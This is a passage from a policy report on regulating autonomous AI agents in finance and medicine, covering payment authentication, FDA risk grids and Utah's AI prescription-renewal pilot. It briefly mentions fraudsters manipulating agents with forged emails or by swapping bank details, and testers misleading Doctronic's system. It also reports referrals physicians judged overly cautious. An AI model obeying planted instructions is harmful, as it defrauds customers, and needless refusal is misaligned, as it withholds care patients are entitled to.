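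It is uncertain how hard supervisors will press institutions to follow the practices. Michelle Bowman chairs the FSB committee behind them and is also the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that she argued in a July speech for lighter regulation where AI use is low-risk. That is compatible with stricter oversight of high-risk agents, but it makes it much more important how uses are classified as low or high risk, and institutions do most of that classification themselves.

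### Singapore, the UK and the US

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under these guidelines, which cover AI agents, institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Reliance serves a similar purpose to autonomy in the FSB's list. The Authority's guidelines aren't law even once issued, but it can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses that firm.

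The UK has chosen to apply its existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority published the Mills Review, which covers AI in retail finance, in July 2026. It did so after members of Parliament criticized the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026). The result was no new rules for the sector, according to the title of Hodge's article, *No new rules as U.K. financial services sector champions AI* (2026).

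The FCA followed in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI testing schemes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary published as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework. Only the framework is binding. Lawyers expect the FCA to use its powers in response to AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

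The Bank of England supervises the largest UK banks through the Prudential Regulation Authority. Its main expectations on models date from 2023 and cover AI models as well as older statistical ones. They focus on whether a bank has validated a model and understands its weaknesses. This kind of review may not catch some agent failures, such as an agent using a sound model but acting on a forged email.

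FINRA makes the most restrictive suggestion, that firms keep agents out of systems for trading, payments and changing accounts. For payments, this has much the same effect as the FSB's option of having a person execute every transaction. The restriction on changing accounts is also useful, because a fraudster who can get an agent to replace a customer's bank details doesn't need the agent to send money. The next routine payment will go to the wrong account, and the employee who releases it will see nothing unusual.

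### Payment rules written for people

Institutions can choose their own thresholds for agents, but the law already sets some amounts for payments in general. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must usually check that the person starting an online payment is its customer. The customer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The UK kept similar rules when it left the EU.

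An AI agent has no fingerprint, and a password shared with one is no longer something only the customer knows. If the customer gives the agent the password and access to the phone, the bank receives two valid proofs and can't tell whether they came from the customer, the agent or a thief. If the customer keeps them, the agent has to stop and ask before each payment. The law then in effect requires prior approval, although it was written to stop fraud, without agents in mind.

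The rules also tie each online approval to one amount and one payee. The bank must show both to the customer, and the approval is void if either changes. This suits a person at an online checkout, but not someone who tells an agent to book any reasonable flight to Rome for less than €300, because neither the airline nor the price is known when the person gives the instruction.

The exceptions also suit agents poorly. A bank may skip the check on an online payment of up to €30, but it must check again once a series of such payments exceeds €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent could reach that limit in seconds, while a person might take a week. A bank may also skip the check for payees on the customer's trusted list, whatever the amount. An agent could therefore need approval for a €40 purchase from a new shop but not for a mistaken €40,000 transfer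 to a supplier on the list.

The EU rules exempt businesses from strong customer authentication when they pay through dedicated corporate systems, provided the national authority is satisfied that these are at least as secure. An agent in a corporate treasury could work within such a system, under whatever thresholds the company sets, but a consumer's shopping agent usually can't.

A better rule for consumers might let the customer approve a mandate once, with a list of payees or types of purchase, a spending cap and an expiry date. The agent would pay under its own identifier, and the bank would refuse anything outside the mandate. Terminal 3's payroll system in Singapore already does something similar inside a company. The FSB's draft moves toward such a rule by recommending separate identifiers for agents and permissions that adjust to circumstances, because access controls designed for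 people have limitations when agents use them.

A mandate wouldn't settle whether the customer, the bank or the agent's developer pays for mistakes. The EU's Payment Services Directive generally makes banks refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. But it has no specific rule for cases where the customer authorised the agent but didn't want the purchase, such as when an agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong flight within its spending cap.

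## Medical devices: the FDA's scales of autonomy and harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cannot rely on a monetary approval threshold as a bank can, because a wrong diagnosis has no transaction value. Under binding law, it instead considers whether a health professional can check the software's reasoning before acting on it. If so, the software can often stay outside device regulation. In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on products that use generative AI. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would judge software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

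### When a doctor can check the reasoning

Under US law, software meant to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The examples of software that fails a criterion come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance on how it interprets the law.

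| The software must | Example of software that fails |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Tells one type of stroke from another on a scan |
| Work from medical information such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes |
| Give a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
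| Let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which facts mattered |

Whether the FDA regulates software as a device can depend on whether a doctor can review the basis for its suggestions. The mammogram software, trained on 100,000 cases, reads a patient's record and lists options for the doctor to consider. The doctor has time to think, but the FDA still counts the software as a device because the doctor can't see what information went in, whether the training data resembled their own patients, or which facts most influenced the list. Another of the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, is not regulated as a device because it names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match it, and reports any missing data.

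In effect, the law relies on doctors to catch bad recommendations from software. The FDA has less reason to test the software first if a doctor can do this, but otherwise someone else has to check whether it is right.

Urgency also matters, because a doctor in a hurry can't review much. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but the agency would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when people must act fast, and that they may then follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared.

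This test has a weakness: software can pass if a doctor could review its reasoning, even if no doctor does. A hospital could buy software with excellent explanations and then give its doctors two minutes per patient, which may be too little time to review them.

The guidance doesn't mention AI agents by name, but the criteria cover software that takes medical action by itself. If a program orders an antibiotic without asking, it replaces the doctor's judgement, and nobody can review its reasons before the order is placed. The same program might not be regulated if it only listed suitable antibiotics for a doctor to choose from. An agent that books appointments can act alone without counting as a medical device, because US law excludes administrative software.

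The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives only one answer, which the 2022 version clearly treated as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. It defended its earlier position as recently as January 2025, according to the National Law Review.

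A program can now recommend one specific antibiotic, for example, based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This is still prior approval, because a professional must decide whether to prescribe it. But the professional approves one answer instead of choosing between several, and thinking of a missing alternative takes more effort than comparing two on a screen. The developer also has to judge, at least initially, when only one option is appropriate.

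### What an autonomous eye test had to prove

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A member of staff in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

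Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues reported the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. At ten US primary care sites, they enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The company locked the software before the trial began. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after about four hours of training, so the trial tested the product with its likely users. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of the same patients, and experts at an independent reading centre graded those for comparison.

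The trial had preset targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test catches) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom a test correctly clears). Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software caught 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the other 621. Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

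Both figures beat their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, and 100 of them have retinopathy. At the trial's rates, IDx-DR would miss about 13 of the 100 and refer the other 87, along with about 84 healthy people, so roughly half of the referrals would be unnecessary. These errors are easier to accept because retinopathy usually develops slowly, and a missed patient should have another test a year later. A healthy patient who is referred loses an afternoon at the eye clinic.

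The FDA also authorised IDx-DR only for adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for use with one model of camera. "Autonomous" here means that no doctor interprets the image. IDx-DR doesn't prescribe or deliver treatment, so its trial is weak evidence for letting other software do so.

IDx-DR was also easy to test because it can give only two results, apart from reporting that a photograph is unusable. A chatbot that answers any medical question isn't limited to a few outputs, so one pair of percentages can't describe its performance.

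### The FDA's grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a paper about this problem in medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. According to its introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations about evidence. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

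Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

The FDA's grid has two axes. The first describes what the software does, from giving non-directive information, such as a risk score, to giving information that directs someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second describes the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The products below follow examples from the FDA's discussion paper, as described in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review.

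| Product | What it does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs a person to act | Limited |
| Tells someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Directs a person to act | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat by itself | Acts fully autonomously | Lower than for starting stroke treatment by itself |

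The chest pain adviser takes no action, but it ranks high because false reassurance could keep someone at home during a heart attack. A rule based only on autonomy would miss this risk. The antibiotic prescriber acts alone, but a mistake would usually do less harm than wrongly giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause bleeding in the brain. For a patient with a penicillin allergy, though, the wrong antibiotic could be fatal. The prescriber's place on the grid should therefore depend on how reliably it identifies patients it shouldn't treat.

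The two axes resemble the usual way of assessing device risk, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that oversight decreases as software becomes more autonomous, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Autonomy is only a rough guide to that likelihood, because an accurate system working alone may do less harm than an inaccurate one with a distracted supervisor.

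A few details affect where a product falls on these scales. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. A conversation can start with general information and drift into telling someone what to do. The FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a mistake. It also counts unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a chest pain advice tool that sends everyone to hospital isn't automatically safe.

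The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* (2026). In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise place similar products differently. The Chamber also worries that abrupt category lines would encourage companies to design around the lines instead of the actual risk. It opposes treating every patient-facing tool as riskier, since preparing someone for a future appointment is much safer than telling them to change their medication now.

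A bigger gap is that companies can't yet work out from the grid what they have to do. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't specified what evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes. The FDA also hasn't settled which generative AI functions count as devices.

### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA's suggested approach to evidence borrows from how medicine trains and licenses people. An exam can't cover every patient a doctor will meet, so licensing bodies test a range of skills and then expect supervised practice. A "competency-based" assessment of software would similarly start by running the product through standard test cases (benchmarking) and then confirm the results in clinical conditions.

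The assessment would cover the finished product, not just the AI model inside it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that instructions, safeguards, information sources and the user interface can all change how the product performs. A company couldn't rely on a model's high score on a medical exam if its own app cut off the model's warnings.

The paper lists ten elements to benchmark, grouped under safety, clinical proficiency, generalizability and, for agents, the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Testers might check whether the chest pain adviser recognises an emergency that becomes apparent slowly over a long conversation. They could reword the same symptoms, use different dialects, or try to talk it into answering questions outside its purpose. It would fail a test if it refused questions it should answer or sounded certain when the evidence is disputed.

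Clinical confirmation could take five forms:

- Run the product on past patients' real data.
- Run it alongside live care but hide its outputs, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
- Have trained actors play patients.
- Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
- Run a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients as they use it.

The FDA suggests that only some products would need a prospective study. In shadow deployment, nobody sees the outputs, so no patient is exposed to a mistake. But for the same reason, it can't show whether doctors would accept bad advice, or whether a patient with chest pain would actually go to hospital. The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would produce reliable enough evidence.

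The choice of comparison matters for autonomy. The FDA might compare an open-ended product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. According to Digital Health Insights, the paper also distinguishes a device working in a team with a clinician from one in a fully autonomous workflow. A trial of the team can't justify removing the clinician, who may have corrected the software's worst errors. A company that wants more autonomy for its product would need to test it at that level of autonomy.

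The approach sets no general pass mark, and the FDA asks how large the studies should be. Lenz thinks the new vocabulary may add confusion, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more serious objection is that the paper doesn't explain how to set design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Companies derive their pass marks from those requirements. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks.

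### Less evidence before release, more after

The FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. As part of that monitoring, a company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The company could watch for drift, such as worse results after a hospital starts seeing different kinds of patients.

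Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money before they had any revenue. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen, because the FDA has been reluctant to make similar trades for other devices, although it has endorsed them.

Monitoring works better for common errors than for rare ones. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong and clinicians review 500 answers a month, they will see a dangerous one every 20 months on average. Patients may have received many more dangerous answers by then. The trade therefore makes more sense for the poison ivy adviser than for the chest pain adviser.

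The FDA also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should share the work of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate the tools. But a device maker that rents its model from an AI company may not control the model, and an update by that company could change the product without the device maker doing anything. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates.

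### Questions about medical agents

In the paper, the FDA proposes no separate framework for AI agents and accepts that some may not be devices. It asks whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps alone, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review their work. The suggested benchmark for agents covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool returns an error, and stopping to involve a person before an irreversible action. The FDA also asks whether other AI agents could help with monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate those agents.

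The grid is harder to apply to agents because it rates each function of a product separately, while an assessment of an agent would need to cover the whole sequence of actions. Suppose an agent reads a blood test, changes a patient's dose, sends the prescription to a pharmacy and cancels a follow-up appointment that now looks unnecessary. Cancelling an appointment seems harmless by itself, but if the agent misread the blood test, that appointment was the patient's best chance of someone noticing the mistake.

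Few products are close to this level of autonomy. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. It says UpDoc's AI holds the conversation, but with an underlying fixed protocol and a clinician supervising. The two may disagree about whether the conversation counts as the regulated part. Either way, UpDoc's design keeps the language model from acting as an independent doctor. Utah's trial of prescription renewals by an AI allows more autonomy.

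### The EU and the UK

Rule 11 of the EU's binding Medical Device Regulation classifies software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Whether a doctor can check the software matters less. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It moves to class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible damage. An independent body must assess products in class IIa or above before they go on sale.

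The FDA lists software alerts about dangerous drug interactions in prescriptions among the functions that can stay outside device regulation. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software detecting drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, although a doctor still made the decision. The ruling applied the law that preceded the current Medical Device Regulation.

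Rule 22 is more directly about autonomy. It puts a treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are automatic defibrillators and closed-loop systems. Closed-loop systems, such as some insulin pumps, measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI are separate.

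In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies regulations based on older EU directives. These put much medical software in the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares for itself that the product complies. The MHRA says it intends to move more software into higher classes. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test AI devices together to learn what evidence the rules should require. British law has no scale of autonomy like the one in the FDA's paper, so a manufacturer must justify an autonomous function through the product's intended purpose, risk assessment and clinical evidence.

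## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by an AI

Utah is testing an AI system from Doctronic, a start-up based in New York, that may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. This would give it a larger role in treatment than IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised to read a photograph and leave treatment to doctors. Utah allows the trial through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator suspends certain rules for one company, for a limited time and on agreed conditions, to see how a new product performs. Doctronic's agreement with the state is binding.

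### The rules Utah suspended

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it grant temporary exemptions to companies testing AI in any industry. Doctronic signed its agreement with the Office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. The pilot started in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

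The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, lets Doctronic's AI authorise a renewal and send it to a pharmacist. Normally that could count as practising medicine without a licence, so the Division promised not to take action over it. The Division also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Unlike a telehealth provider, Doctronic doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient.

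The exemption lasts 12 months, and the Office can extend it once by up to another 12. Doctronic must send the Office monthly reports and tell patients that they are dealing with an AI. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which would end Doctronic's protection from enforcement. This gives the state a legal way to stop the trial, but it depends on officials noticing a problem.

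### Which prescriptions the AI can renew

Utah judges risk mostly by the type of drug and the type of decision. The agreement lists 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of refills, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

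The agreement excludes controlled substances, and Axios reports that painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are excluded. The painkiller exclusion presumably covers only controlled drugs such as opioids, because ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are on the list of drugs the AI may renew.

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is about to run out of blood pressure tablets. She proves her identity online and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The AI checks that the name matches, then looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. It asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and whether she has had the blood tests she needs. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the prescription goes to her pharmacy with a note that an AI produced it. The service costs her $4.

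The AI must pass the case to a Doctronic physician if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is too complicated. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

### Three phases of review

The agreement releases the AI in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
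| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase 1 requires prior approval. Phases 2 and 3 are audits, because the patient may have taken the tablets before a physician reviews the case.

In phase 1, the signed agreement requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients in total. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* and Mondaq both report instead that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The list's 192 drugs fall into nine classes, so a rule for each class would require 2,250 reviews before the AI could work alone in all of them. It would also guarantee 250 reviews for drugs that prevent blood clots, where a mistake can cause a stroke or serious bleeding. Only five drugs on the list are in that class. If each patient asked for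 one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the first 250 patients reviewed under the agreement would be taking one of those five.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state has since said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase 1 before phase 2 can start. So 250 seems to be a minimum, and officials decide when the evidence is good enough.

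### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Some accounts report that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and others report 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that both figures come from the state's data.

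The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. The 97% includes every renewal that either physician found appropriate. For 100 typical requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
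| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this was right | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this was too cautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better measure of agreement. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also checked the 91% of cases the first had not doubted, they would probably have questioned some of those renewals.

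According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so even the 91% doesn't show that the renewals were safe. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve a drug that was no longer safe.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and radio station KUER, mentions 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. It doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed or make clear whether the volunteers or Doctronic's physicians raised the concerns,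 so the independent review hasn't yet produced a usable error rate.

Between January and September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% recommendation rate, probably because the two figures measure different things. Some patients may have failed the identity check or given up before the AI reached a decision.

The AI hadn't begun renewing prescriptions without prior approval seven months into the pilot, when Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. Nonalgorithmic's November article describes the later phases as part of the design but doesn't report that either has started. The AI's record so far therefore covers only its work with a physician.

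The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months of the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office, and Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they tried to mislead the system, but the Office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

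### What 250 reviews can show

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes errors will often make none in 250 cases. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small.

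For 250 reviews without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. An AI with that error rate would make 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviews without an error, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. If phases 1 and 2 produced no errors, their 1,250 reviews would lower the bound to 0.24%, or about 1 in 420.

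A single error in 250 reviews raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.9%. In Doctronic's first five months, about 3% of the recommended renewals were accepted by neither physician, although a physician who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found an error by the AI.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, 250 reviews that find no errors provide about as much evidence as 125 reviews that would have caught any error, and the bound doubles to 2.4%.

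The error rate for a particular drug can be much higher than the overall rate. If seven reviews of drugs that prevent clots found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would still be about 35%. This uncertainty is the best argument for counting reviews by drug class, which the secondary accounts wrongly assumed Utah was doing.

The AI must also stay the same for old reviews to count as evidence about it. IDx-DR's maker locked its software before the trial, but Doctronic's agreement allows continuous improvement. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious. That may well help patients, but a less cautious AI would need new reviews. The Office said it welcomed the caution and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

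The state need not demand an error rate of zero, because doctors also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. A fair test would compare the AI with ordinary renewals on the same kinds of patients. The agreement instead requires Doctronic to compare the AI's decisions with those of physicians reviewing the same cases.

### The medical board's objection

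The state's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division, learned about the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members, most of them doctors, signed a letter dated 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision because a patient's condition may have changed, and that people who keep renewing without such a decision can spend years on the wrong treatment.

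The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that many of their suggestions had been adopted. It also pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. But the state had chosen these reviewers without telling its own medical board. This was odd, because Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, promised to share its results with that board.

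The reply answered the demand for immediate suspension well, but it did little to address what happens when prior approval ends. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised that question in June, arguing that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. The Office has since set up a working group with the board.

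### Access to health records

Nonalgorithmic quotes a warning from researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, Surescripts records can show that a patient collected her tablets in March, but not that her kidneys have since got worse.

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that a full health record, with laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from hospital stays, would support better decisions. But it argued that many ordinary renewals happen without one. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission, and clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review.

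The comparison has limits, some of which the Office acknowledged. A pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know her. The Office also conceded that records matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's AI handles.

The Office considered requiring patients to either share their records or book a free video appointment, but worried that this would exclude people who have no regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah. It instead recommended that Doctronic be required only to encourage patients to do one or the other, and to record their reasons if they decline both.

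The Office's main reason for thinking this would be safe enough is that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and patients on either normally have regular blood tests. The memorandum itself gives kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of useful information in a full record.

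It also proposes extra checks for several drugs on the list:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots, the AI should ask about bleeding and refer any warning sign to a physician. Patients should see a physician at about day 90, and Doctronic should have current laboratory results before it releases a refill.
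- The AI shouldn't renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone. Long-term users should see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.

These checks are sensible, and they make laboratory results compulsory for some drugs after all. They also support the medical board's complaint. The state's experts removed several risky drugs before launch but left flecainide on the list, and the concerns that led to the new checks came from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. If the state had consulted the boards first, it might have had these safeguards from the start.

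### Federal law and liability

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so the agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

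Doctronic's executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Their position is hard to reconcile with the FDA's view that software that takes medical action by itself can't use the exemption for tools that support a doctor's decision. But unless the FDA acts, Utah's agreement is in practice the main limit on the AI's autonomy.

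The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue if a renewal harms her. But the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Because each renewal costs $4, the cap would be $200 for almost every patient.

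In its May memorandum, the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should accept the resulting liability. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described a cap on damages and compulsory arbitration, relying on the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article of 31 August, but added that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance.

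Liability matters more here than in ordinary care because Utah has weakened professional discipline as a check on careless renewals. The licensing authority can discipline a doctor who carelessly renews a prescription, but an AI has no licence, and the agreement also protects the named prescriber from discipline. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. But she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and warns that a company may later make large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny.

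### Sandboxes as a route to autonomy

A sandbox can produce evidence that a laboratory test can't, such as whether real patients give accurate answers or come back for a second renewal, and it lets a regulator withdraw permission quickly. But the regulator has to judge a project it has an interest in. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and three months later the state assured the medical board that it doesn't promote any private company. A numerical pass mark set before the first patient would have made a later decision to end prior approval easier to trust.

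Utah's second agreement on AI prescription renewals, with Legion Health, also starts with a review of the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion's AI can't renew antipsychotics, and it must refer patients to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

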